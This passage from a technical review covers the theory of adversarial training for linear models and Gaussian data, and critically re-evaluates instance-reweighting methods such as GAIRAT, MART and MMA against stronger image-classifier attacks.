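Li and colleagues found that the direction of w also converges faster under adversarial training. After T steps, the error in direction shrinks like 1/log T with ordinary training, but can shrink roughly like 1/√T with l2 attacks. The part of w perpendicular to the SVM's direction stays bounded, so the direction improves only as fast as w lengthens. A strong attack keeps the loss high enough for w to lengthen quickly. But the faster rate requires a budget just below γ that gets closer to γ as T increases. Nobody knows γ before training, so the result is more useful for explaining why attacks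 help than for choosing a budget.

Their small networks with one hidden layer also fitted clean images of 2s and 9s faster when trained on adversarially perturbed images, although the advantage shrank as the networks got wider. The proofs do not cover these networks.

### Large steps

The 2019 proof for l-infinity attacks requires step sizes exponentially small in the square root of the number of features, which nobody uses in practice. Feng and Paudice removed this condition by proving that adversarial logistic regression converges to the robust SVM's direction for any constant step size, with an error of order ln ln T/ln T after T steps. The two-point example shows that this rate cannot be improved. Its first weight grows like 4 ln T and its second like 4 ln ln T, although the second weight is zero in the limiting direction. After a million steps of size 1, w is still about 12° from the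 direction of (4, 0), so the limit poorly describes a classifier after a realistic amount of training.

Large steps also lose a benefit they have in ordinary logistic regression. Earlier work on that setting showed that the loss may fluctuate at first but eventually falls at every step, and that a suitably large step size reduces the loss after T steps to order 1/T², up to logarithmic factors, instead of 1/T. Feng and Paudice proved that no such guarantee exists under l-infinity attacks. For any T above 64/ε, they construct a data set on which the loss after T steps exceeds a fixed positive constant for every step size. If training continues indefinitely, the loss rises infinitely many times.

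The construction has one example whose first coordinate is 2 and whose other coordinates are smaller than the perturbation budget. The robust SVM gives those other coordinates zero weight. But ‖w‖₁ has a kink where a weight is zero, so gradient steps keep pushing all of these weights past zero at once, and the small errors add up.

The example is extreme. For T = 100, it needs 1.6 billion coordinates, and the constant is at most log(1 + ε/192), or about 0.005 when ε = 1. On any fixed data set that stays separable under attack, the loss still goes to zero roughly like 1/T. The theorem rules out a universal guarantee, but it is not evidence that large steps usually fail.

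### Regression: interpolate, shrink or give up

The squared error of a regression model reaches zero at a finite set of weights, so they do not grow forever. With m examples, targets tᵢ and weights β, the adversarial training loss is

average of (|tᵢ − β·xᵢ| + ε‖β‖∗)².

Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues (2023), in *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression*, worked out how the solution changes with ε.

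When there are more features than examples and many choices of β fit every target exactly, adversarial training finds the exact fit with the smallest dual norm, for any ε up to a threshold. *Surprises in adversarially-trained linear regression* (2022) reported this behaviour earlier. Ridge regression and the Lasso approach such a fit only as their penalties shrink to zero.

The difference comes from the absolute value inside the square. In ridge regression, a tiny error on one example costs almost nothing, so it always pays to shrink β a little. In adversarial training, an error of size h raises that example's loss by about 2hε‖β‖∗, which is proportional to h. Shrinking β has to save more than that. Let αᵢ be the rate at which the smallest dual norm of an exact fit grows as target i increases. The exact fit is then optimal as long as ε is at most

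1/(m × the largest |αᵢ|).

At the other extreme, β = 0 is optimal once ε reaches ‖Σᵢtᵢxᵢ‖/Σᵢ|tᵢ|, with the numerator measured in the attacker's norm. For example, suppose the attacks are l2 and the training data are (1, 0, 0) with target 3 and (0, 1, 0) with target 4. The smallest exact fit is β = (3, 4, 0). Here α = (0.6, 0.8), so adversarial training returns this fit for every ε up to 0.625. The solution then shrinks gradually as ε increases, reaching zero at ε = 5/7 ≈ 0.714 and staying there for larger ε.

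An exact fit to noisy targets also fits the noise, but it offers some protection against attacks, because an attack of size ε on a new input raises the root-mean-square error by at most ε‖β‖∗. When Ribeiro and colleagues added features in simulations with 60 examples, the threshold rose. Extra features can also make the model more vulnerable to attack when the norms do not match. Their bound on the damage from l-infinity attacks to the exact fit with the smallest l2 norm grows with the square root of the number of features.

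With fewer features than examples, adversarial training can match the Lasso for l-infinity attacks and ridge regression for l2 attacks. Ribeiro and colleagues proved this for suitable budgets when the features are distributed symmetrically around zero. One case is easy to check. Suppose every feature averages zero over the training set and every prediction is below its target. The mean absolute error then equals the average target, t̄, whatever β is, and the loss becomes

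mean squared error + 2εt̄‖β‖∗ + ε²‖β‖∗².

The penalty now depends on β only through its norm. For l-infinity attacks, this is the l1 norm, and the solution is the same as the Lasso's for some coefficient. For l2 attacks, the solution is the same as ridge regression's. On data from 442 diabetes patients with ten features each, l-infinity training and the Lasso gave almost indistinguishable weights across the range of penalties. The weights from l2 training also resembled those from ridge regression, except that l2 training set them to exactly zero when ε was large, which ridge regression never does.

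These models can also be used for ordinary prediction, with a perturbation budget ε that shrinks as the amount of data grows, as in the kernel method of Ribeiro and colleagues. This choice of ε does not suit a security application, because a real attacker's budget does not shrink when the defender collects more data.

### Clean and robust error for Gaussian data

The results on separable data describe the training points. Calculating errors on new points requires an assumption about their distribution, and most exact analyses assume Gaussian classes. Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi (2020), in *Precise Statistical Analysis of Classification Accuracies for Adversarial Training*, derived the clean and robust accuracy of adversarially trained classifiers for two Gaussian classes and any lp budget with p ≥ 1. They use this to explain why adversarial training often raises robust accuracy but lowers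 clean accuracy, and why the effect depends heavily on the type of attack, the amount of data and the number of parameters. *Sharp Statistical Guarantees for Adversarially Robust Gaussian Classification* (2020) gives matching upper and lower bounds on how much data robust classification needs in this setting.

Part of the trade-off remains even with unlimited data. Suppose the classes are equally common and centred at μ and −μ, with the same covariance matrix Σ. The most accurate classifier on clean data has w = Σ⁻¹μ. Under l2 attacks of size ε, smaller than the length of μ, the best classifier of any kind is also linear. Kumano (2026), in *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures*, gives its weights:

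w = (Σ + τI)⁻¹μ, where τ is the number for which τ‖w‖₂ = ε.

Here I is the identity matrix. The attack thus has the same effect on the best w as extra noise of variance τ in every direction.

For example, let μ = (2, 0.5), with a standard deviation of 1 in the first coordinate and 0.2 in the second. The second coordinate separates the classes only slightly but has little noise, so the clean classifier relies on it heavily, and an attack of size 0.5 can cancel that separation.

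| Classifier | w | Clean error | Error under l2 attack of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best on clean data | (2, 12.5) | 0.07% | 11.0% |
| Best under attack | (1.71, 2.37) | 0.47% | 3.8% |

If the noise were equal in every direction, both classifiers would point along μ and an l2 attack would create no trade-off.

Sabelli (2026), in *Homogenization of $\ell_2$-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions*, follows the errors during training by stochastic gradient descent that uses each example only once. As the number of features grows, the random learning curve approaches a fixed curve computable from a system of differential equations. The theory covers logistic regression and least squares on mixtures of two Gaussians, under $\ell_2$ attacks.

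The sharpest results are for least squares with inputs from a single Gaussian. If the targets contain no noise, ordinary training with a suitable constant step size moves steadily closer to the solution, because the errors, and so the steps, shrink to zero. In adversarial training, no constant step size guarantees this, because the worst-case error is still positive at the best weights and each new example still moves them. Up to constant factors, the loss behaves as in ordinary least squares with an l2 penalty and a step size that both adapt during training. When training converges, it reaches a ridge regression solution, which agrees with the fixed-sample results for l2 attacks.

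### Learning the robust rule from a prompt

Kumano applies the Gaussian formula to linear transformers, simplified versions of the networks behind language models. The model receives N labelled examples of a new task and must classify one more input without changing its weights. An attacker can alter that last input but not the examples.

Kumano proved that a single adversarially pretrained transformer can approach the lowest possible robust error on new tasks. For suitable transformer weights, the gap shrinks like 1/N. Pretraining without attacks does not achieve this even with unlimited data, although the formula implies an exception when Σ⁻¹μ and (Σ + τI)⁻¹μ point in the same direction. Robust predictions also need more examples in the prompt than ordinary predictions.

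The assumptions are strong. Every task uses the same μ and Σ and differs only by a random rotation, so the transformer can learn almost everything about a new task during pretraining except its orientation. The attack is measured in the l2 norm and is smaller than the length of μ. The transformer also needs at least one layer for each distinct noise level among the directions in which the classes differ, so it needs at least two in the example above.

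## Does distance weighting help adversarial training?

As the weights of a linear model grow during adversarial training on separable data, the nearest points increasingly determine its decision boundary. Several groups have tried to strengthen this effect in neural networks by giving examples near the boundary more weight in the loss, or by giving each example its own perturbation budget. Their first results looked strong, but most of the gains shrank under better attacks, and one prominent method was less robust than ordinary adversarial training.

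### Estimating the distance

Unlike a linear classifier, a neural network has no formula for the distance from an example to its decision boundary. The boundary is curved, and finding the nearest point on it is generally intractable, so training has to use an estimate of the distance.

One estimate of a point's distance to the decision boundary is the number of steps PGD needs to change the prediction. In the worked example with w = (3, 4), b = −5 and x = (3, 1), steps of 0.5 take the point across the boundary on the third step. That suggests an l-infinity distance of at most 1.5, and the true distance is 1.14.

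An estimate that takes less computation is the probability that the network gives the correct class minus the highest probability it gives any wrong class. This requires no search, but it behaves like a score margin rather than a distance. For two classes and the logistic loss, it equals tanh(m/2), where m is the score margin. For a point with m = 1, doubling w and b raises the estimate from 0.46 to 0.76 without moving the boundary.

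The most direct way to measure an example's distance to the decision boundary is to search for the smallest successful perturbation. In *MMA Training*, Ding, Sharma and colleagues (2018) run PGD with a trial budget to get a direction, then use bisection to find where a line in that direction crosses the boundary. This gives the exact distance for a linear classifier but can overestimate it for a network, because a shorter route may exist in another direction.

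### Weighting by attack steps

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Geometry-aware Instance-reweighted Adversarial Training*, count attack steps. Their method goes by the name GAIRAT. Let κ be the number of steps for which the network still classifies the image correctly, out of a maximum of K, usually 10. An image that the network gets wrong without any attack has κ = 0. GAIRAT multiplies each example's adversarial loss by

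ω = ½(1 + tanh(λ + 5(1 − 2κ/K)))

and rescales the weights within each batch. With λ = 0, the weight before rescaling is above 0.98 for κ up to 3, 0.5 at κ = 5, 0.018 at κ = 7 and 0.00005 at κ = 10. All examples have equal weight for the first part of training, because distances to a boundary that has hardly formed mean little.

The step count stops tracking distance well before it reaches 10. With the paper's step size of 0.007 and budget of 0.031, an attack that moves in a straight line reaches the edge of the allowed region on its fifth step. An image first misclassified on the eighth step may be no farther from the decision boundary than one first misclassified on the fifth, but its weight is about 200 times smaller.

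Zhang and colleagues give two reasons for weighting examples unequally. First, they argue that a network's limited capacity should go to the examples that shape the boundary, because networks that fit clean images perfectly still could not fit the attacked versions in 100 passes through the data. Second, as training goes on, the attack fails on a growing majority of the images. These outweigh the few on which it still succeeds, and robust accuracy on new images starts to fall.

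Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, in a comparison with the SVM, that the loss already gives more weight to difficult examples, but they think this is not enough in adversarial training. A network trained on the highest-loss perturbations learns to keep those losses low, so the size of the loss indicates less reliably which examples matter.

"Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training" reports that on CIFAR-10, at the end of training, GAIRAT raised robust accuracy under 20-step PGD from 46.7 to 53.8 percent, while clean accuracy fell by only about a point. At the best point during training, it raised robust accuracy from 52.0 to 57.8 percent, though the paper chose that point by robust accuracy on the test images. The paper concludes that robustness and accuracy need not conflict.

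### The re-evaluation

Hitaj, Masi and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training*, made one change to the attack, multiplying the network's class scores by 10 before computing the loss that PGD uses. This changes the direction of the search but not the network's predictions, since the highest score stays the highest. The table gives accuracy in percent for networks trained only on CIFAR-10. The longer attack uses 40 steps from each of five random starts.

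| Training | Clean | PGD, 20 steps | Longer PGD | 20 steps, scores × 10 | Longer, scores × 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adversarial training | 86.6 | 46.7 | 46.1 | 52.6 | 50.0 |
| GAIRAT | 85.5 | 53.8 | 50.3 | 43.9 | 43.3 |

Scaling the scores makes the attack weaker against ordinary adversarial training and much stronger against GAIRAT. If we compare the lowest figure in each row, GAIRAT goes from 4 points ahead of ordinary adversarial training to 3 points behind it.

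Hitaj and colleagues blame gradient masking, where the gradient contains too little information to guide the attack. In their view, rescaling the losses biases the network towards some examples and leaves it with this weakness. Adding PGD steps hardly strengthened the attack, so the usual check for whether an attack stopped too early would have missed the problem.

This could happen because the gradient of the cross-entropy loss pushes the input towards all the wrong classes at once, in proportion to their probabilities. Suppose the correct class has a score of 1, the runner-up 0.8 and eight other classes 0. The runner-up then gets only 22 percent of the push. Multiplying all the scores by 10 raises its share to 99.7 percent, so the attack moves the input towards the class that is easiest to reach. If GAIRAT leaves the scores close together, much of ordinary PGD's push would go towards classes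 that are harder to reach.

An appendix to the GAIRAT paper contains a similar warning. Under the Carlini–Wagner (CW) attack, which tries to shrink the gap between the scores of the correct class and the runner-up, GAIRAT's accuracy on a smaller network fell to around 40 percent. Zhang and colleagues attribute the drop to a mismatch between the attacks used in training and testing, and report that ordinary adversarial training fell just as far. But *Probabilistic Margins for Instance Reweighting in Adversarial Training* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2021) reports that under a CW attack on the same type of network, ordinary adversarial training kept 51.6 percent accuracy and GAIRAT 39.9 percent. Both methods had trained on PGD perturbations, so the mismatch can't be the main cause of GAIRAT's drop.

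### Weighting the examples a network gets wrong

*Improving Adversarial Robustness Requires Revisiting Misclassified Examples* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2020) begins with an experiment comparing two groups of training images. One was the 13 percent that an adversarially trained network misclassified without any attack, and the other was an equal number that it classified correctly. Retraining without perturbing the misclassified images sharply reduced robustness, while leaving the correctly classified ones unperturbed had only a slight effect.

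Their method, MART, weights a penalty added to the adversarial loss, rather than the adversarial loss itself. The penalty grows with the difference between the predicted probabilities on the clean and attacked versions of an image, and MART multiplies it by one minus the probability of the correct class on the clean image. This factor is 0.1 when that probability is 90 percent and 0.8 when it is 20 percent. MART also adds a term to the adversarial loss to penalise a high probability for the most likely wrong class.

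In their tests on CIFAR-10, MART had 55.6 percent accuracy under 20-step PGD, compared with 47.6 for ordinary adversarial training and 50.3 for TRADES, a popular method that applies a similar penalty equally to all examples. Removing the confidence factor made MART less robust to PGD, the only attack they used to test this change.

MART's advantage over TRADES did not last when Wang, Liu and colleagues tested the methods with AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks. An image counts as robust only if the network classifies it correctly under every attack. On the smaller of their two networks, 48.4 percent of images were robust with MART, 48.1 percent with TRADES and 44.9 percent with ordinary adversarial training. On the larger network, TRADES was ahead of MART by 2 points.

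The ranking also changed under AutoAttack for networks trained with 500,000 extra images. Wang, Zou and colleagues reported 65.0 percent for MART under PGD and 63.1 for a method based on TRADES. Zhang and colleagues list AutoAttack results of 56.3 percent for MART and 59.5 for the TRADES-based method. Adding GAIRAT's weights and CW perturbations to the TRADES-based method's training gave 59.6.

### Replacing the step count with probabilities

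Wang, Liu and colleagues kept GAIRAT's aim but objected to its measure of distance. In one example, ordinary PGD had not fooled the network after 50 steps, so the image looked very safe, but a version with momentum and better step sizes fooled it on step 15. They therefore used the difference between class probabilities, usually computed on the attacked image, and gave larger weights to examples where this difference was small or negative.

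The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack on the smaller network, in percent, for three training losses and three ways of weighting the examples.

| Training loss | Equal weights | Attack steps | Probability difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adversarial training | 44.9 | 36.3 | 44.1 |
| MART | 48.4 | 46.0 | 47.2 |
| TRADES | 48.1 | 44.4 | 50.6 |

Weighting by attack steps lowered accuracy in every row. Weighting by probability difference did less harm, but it beat equal weights only with TRADES. On the larger network that gain shrank from 2.5 points to 0.5, and clean accuracy fell from 86.4 to 84.0 percent. Wang, Liu and colleagues present their method as the new state of the art, and the TRADES version had the highest AutoAttack figure on both networks. Their results support replacing the step count with the probability difference much more strongly than they support weighting examples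 at all.

The successful combination, with TRADES, also used much gentler weights. An attacked image with a probability difference of −0.5 counts 2.7 times as much as one with +0.5, compared with about 11,000 times as much under the settings used for ordinary adversarial training. The gentler weights may partly explain the success, but accuracy fell when the same weights were used with MART.

### A budget for each example

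Ding and colleagues change the size of the perturbation instead of the weight. Their method, max-margin adversarial (MMA) training, perturbs each correctly classified example just far enough to reach the decision boundary and lowers the loss there. They proved that a small enough step to lower this loss increases the example's distance from the boundary. Once that distance exceeds a cap, d_max, the example drops out of the adversarial part of the loss. MMA trains on misclassified examples without perturbing them, which sharply reduced robustness in the MART experiment.

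Adversarial training with a fixed budget guarantees less than MMA training. It raises a lower bound on an example's distance from the decision boundary if the budget is smaller than that distance, but only an upper bound if the budget is larger, in which case the distance may shrink. Ding and colleagues tracked 500 training images under l2 attacks to see whether this mattered. After training with a fixed budget of 2.5, 37.8 percent of the images lay within 0.05 of the boundary, compared with 20.4 percent after MMA training.

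They tested each CIFAR-10 network with 320 attacks per image, using both PGD attacks on the network itself and perturbations computed on other networks. The table gives accuracy in percent for several l-infinity budgets.

| Training | Clean | 8/255 | 16/255 | 24/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed budget, 8/255 | 85.1 | 46.5 | 12.3 | 1.6 |
| Fixed budget, 16/255 | 68.9 | 46.1 | 22.7 | 7.0 |
| Fixed budget, 24/255 | 10.9 | 10.3 | 10.0 | 9.7 |
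| MMA, cap 20/255 | 86.6 | 46.9 | 16.6 | 3.3 |
| MMA, cap 32/255 | 84.4 | 47.2 | 18.9 | 4.8 |
| TRADES | 84.9 | 52.9 | 18.2 | 3.6 |

When tested at 8/255, the usual budget, MMA scores less than a point higher than training with a fixed budget of 8/255, and TRADES scores much higher than both. MMA's main advantage is that it is less sensitive to a poorly chosen setting. Training with a fixed budget of 24/255 ruins the network, but MMA with a cap of 32/255 lowers clean accuracy by less than a point compared with training at 8/255.

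These figures would have looked better without the attacks from other networks. For the MMA network with a cap of 32/255, those attacks lowered accuracy at 8/255 by a further 3 points. For a version trained without an extra loss on clean images, they lowered it from 53.7 to 46.3 percent. Ding and colleagues doubt that gradient masking is responsible, because a gradient-free attack found nothing that PGD had missed on 100 test images. Still, some perturbations made for other networks succeeded where a direct search had failed, so the direct search missed some adversarial examples.

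### Do the nearest examples matter?

GAIRAT gives more weight to examples near the boundary, while MMA shrinks their perturbations. In *Robust Alignment*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of shrinking perturbations. They trained a network on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255 and picked out the correctly classified images that an attack of a tenth of that size could make the network misclassify. Cutting the training perturbations of these images to 0.8/255, or to zero, made almost no difference to the network's robustness, and a suitable small perturbation improved clean accuracy. The same cuts to the other images greatly reduced robustness.

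Wang, Ye and colleagues conclude that neither the weights nor the perturbations of such images matter much for robustness. The experiment supports this for perturbations, but it did not vary the weights. The two groups may also differ greatly in size, unlike the matched groups in the MART experiment, so part of the difference in results could come from changing far more images in one group.

Their own method uses a smaller, fixed perturbation for images near the boundary and trains the network to respond smoothly to mixtures of two attacked versions of the same image. They report a better balance between clean and robust accuracy than 14 earlier methods.

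### How close is this to distance-weighted discrimination?

GAIRAT and DWD both give near points more influence than far ones. Marron and Todd wanted far points to have some influence because an SVM ignores them, whereas Zhang and colleagues wanted to reduce their influence because adversarial training puts too much effort into them. GAIRAT therefore moves towards the SVM, and the move is large. Doubling a point's distance divides its influence by four in DWD. In GAIRAT with λ = 0, going from four attack steps to eight divides the weight by more than 350, in addition to the loss's own effect.

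MMA's ideal objective sums max(0, d_max − distance) over the correctly classified examples. Unlike DWD, it therefore gives equal weight to a small increase in distance for every example below the cap, d_max. Ding and colleagues point out that on separable data this maximises the average distance, whereas an SVM maximises the minimum. The cap prevents a few very distant points from dominating the average.

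None of the papers that introduced GAIRAT, MART, MMA and the probability-based weights cites DWD. The GAIRAT paper compares its weights with the role of support vectors, and the MMA paper compares its objective with the separable SVM's. These methods resemble DWD, but there is no sign that DWD influenced them.

DWD and GAIRAT also compute their weights differently. DWD solves a convex problem that yields the weights, the boundary and the exact distances to it. GAIRAT uses a formula that Zhang and colleagues chose by trial, and applies it to distance estimates that change with every update of the network. An error in those estimates can also perpetuate itself. If the attack fails on an image that lies close to the boundary, GAIRAT treats it as safe and gives it almost no weight, so training does little to fix the weakness that the attack missed.
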